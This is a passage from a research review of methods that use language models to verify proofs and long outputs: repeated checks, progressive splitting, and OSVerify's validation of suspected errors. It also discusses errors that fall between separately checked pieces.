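A model that misses an error once may find it on another attempt. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the error in a wrong proof. If the checks are independent, at least one of twelve will find it 98.6% of the time, but a majority vote will catch it only about 4% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a stricter rule that rejects a proof if any check finds a fault. Its performance improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting hardly improved.

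They also combined repetition with splitting. Their progressive method first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so only proofs that keep passing get all seven checks. The table gives the harmonic mean of the share of wrong proofs rejected and the share of correct proofs accepted.

| Model | Method | Balanced score | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
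| GPT-5-mini | One check | 78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve checks of the whole proof | 87 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive splitting | 85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B | One check | 52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B | Twelve checks of the whole proof | 77 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive splitting | 79 | $0.005 |

For GPT-5-mini, progressive splitting gave most of the benefit of twelve checks at a fifth of the cost. For the weaker model, splitting did slightly better than twelve checks and cost less than a third as much.

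Progressive splitting catches more wrong proofs but also causes more false alarms. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs graded by people, it raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (calculated from the model's other scores) to 82%, and the share of correct proofs rejected from 8% to 15%.

Some of those rejections were justified. Huang, Tang and colleagues read 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms and concluded that ten pointed to critical errors the graders had missed, six concerned minor errors and four were nonsense. Of 20 from Qwen3-30B, 18 were nonsense. The samples are small and the researchers were reviewing their own method, but the result fits the evidence that human graders miss errors. It also suggests that the strict rule suits strong models better than weak ones.

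Repeated checking can't find an error that the model never notices. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI checks of economic theory, notes that if the writer and the checker both accept a flawed lemma, no number of further checks would catch it.

### Checking the suspected errors

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a step to remove false alarms. Their method, OSVerify, looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in its halves and quarters. A separate validator gets the full solution and one suspected error at a time, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator runs 16 times per suspected error. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any suspected error received.

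On research proofs, gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. Models seem much better at confirming an error that someone has pointed out than at finding it themselves.

Nie and colleagues then measured how many wrong solutions each method rejects if it may reject at most 5% of correct ones. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

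| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Reject if any of 16 checks finds a fault | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 16 checks, adjustable threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method rejected too many correct solutions to qualify. The strict rule almost never qualified, which agrees with the results above, since rejecting 15% of correct proofs would also exceed a 5% limit. With an adjustable threshold, increasing the number of whole-solution checks from 16 to 64 left recall about the same on both the Putnam solutions and the research proofs.

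The Putnam results probably overstate how much training helped the validator. The correct Putnam solutions are official ones, while AI models wrote the wrong ones, so a detector could tell them apart partly by style. Training raised recall by 19 points on Putnam and by 4 points on the research proofs, and it didn't help on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote all the solutions.

The 5% limit is also imprecise on the research set, which has only 35 correct solutions, so a method can wrongly reject at most one. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, but they repeated the Putnam test with thresholds chosen on separate problems. In the repeated test, OSVerify caught 45 of 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of 50 correct ones. Repeated whole-solution checks, with a threshold chosen the same way, caught none of the wrong solutions.

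OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, nearly half of them for validation. Adding the validation step also improved Barkallah and colleagues' module-by-module method, raising recall on Hard2Verify from 89.6% to 94.4% with the limit at 5%.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after revision. The main account of this trial doesn't include the number of false alarms the experts had to read.

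### Shorter input or more searching

Progressive splitting and OSVerify both include the full solution in every check and ask the model to concentrate on one piece. Neither method therefore avoids unfamiliar length, and their gains can't come from giving the model short inputs. The gains more likely come from making the model search every part, since in a single reading it might stop after one or two complaints. Searching every part addresses the problem of too many parts, and it would also help a critic that has learned to write roughly four comments however long the output is.

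Claim-by-claim fact-checking and Barkallah and colleagues' modules shorten the input, so they could help a detector trained only on short text. But none of these studies tested such a detector on long outputs with and without splitting. The proof checkers were mostly general-purpose models following a prompt.

OSVerify's trained validator comes closest to testing short-to-long transfer. It was trained mainly on competition mathematics, and the research proofs are substantially longer than the Putnam solutions. Its 4-point gain on the research proofs suggests that some of what it learned carried over, even though it had the full proof in its input. Nie and colleagues didn't train another validator on long proofs for comparison, so we can't tell how much larger the gain could have been.

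Validation addresses the false alarms that accumulate when a detector checks many parts. A developer who adopts splitting without validation may find more errors but send people too many correct outputs to review.

### Errors between the pieces

The main objection to splitting is that every piece of an output can pass while the whole is wrong. Suppose a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n covers numbers of the form 3k and 3k + 1 but omits 3k + 2. Both cases are correct, so a checker that sees only one case at a time will find no error. *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls this a completeness blind spot. It can persist even when software formally verifies each step, if a language model wrote the list of cases and nobody checked the list.

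One reply is to check the links between the pieces as well as the pieces themselves. In Barkallah and colleagues' format, the final theorem is also a module. Checking it means checking whether the two cases together prove the theorem, so a checker could notice a missing case at that step. In the First Proof test, they also added a step that compares the theorem with the original problem, in case the proof is for a different problem.

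An example from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows a link check working. An early part of the solution proves that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later part assumes this means all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 3 and −5. The checker was given the early conclusion alongside the later argument and caught the mismatch without having to read everything between them.

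This works because the later argument relies on the earlier one. In the medical report that gives a follow-up of 12 months in one section and 18 in another, neither statement relies on the other, so there is no link to check. A fact-checker with good outside sources could sometimes catch a contradiction without comparing the two claims, because at least one of them must be false. But the report itself may be the only source for a trial's length of follow-up.

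Another approach is to include the whole output in every check, which gives the model a chance to notice conflicts between different parts. But this loses the advantage of short inputs. A model that loses track of distant passages in a long report will still do so when the prompt tells it to concentrate on one page.

A consistency check might make fewer comparisons by grouping the extracted claims by subject and comparing only those in the same group. A hundred claims in 20 groups of five would require 200 comparisons instead of 4,950. This could catch the two conflicting follow-up periods, but it would miss contradictions between claims in different groups. It would also miss most omissions, because the extracted claims don't include what the report left out.

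The main results for these proof checkers don't separate dispersed errors from errors confined to one place, so they don't show how many errors are missed because of splitting. Researchers could find out by planting both kinds of error in the same long documents and comparing whole-document checks, separate checks of each piece, and separate checks followed by a check for consistency across the pieces.
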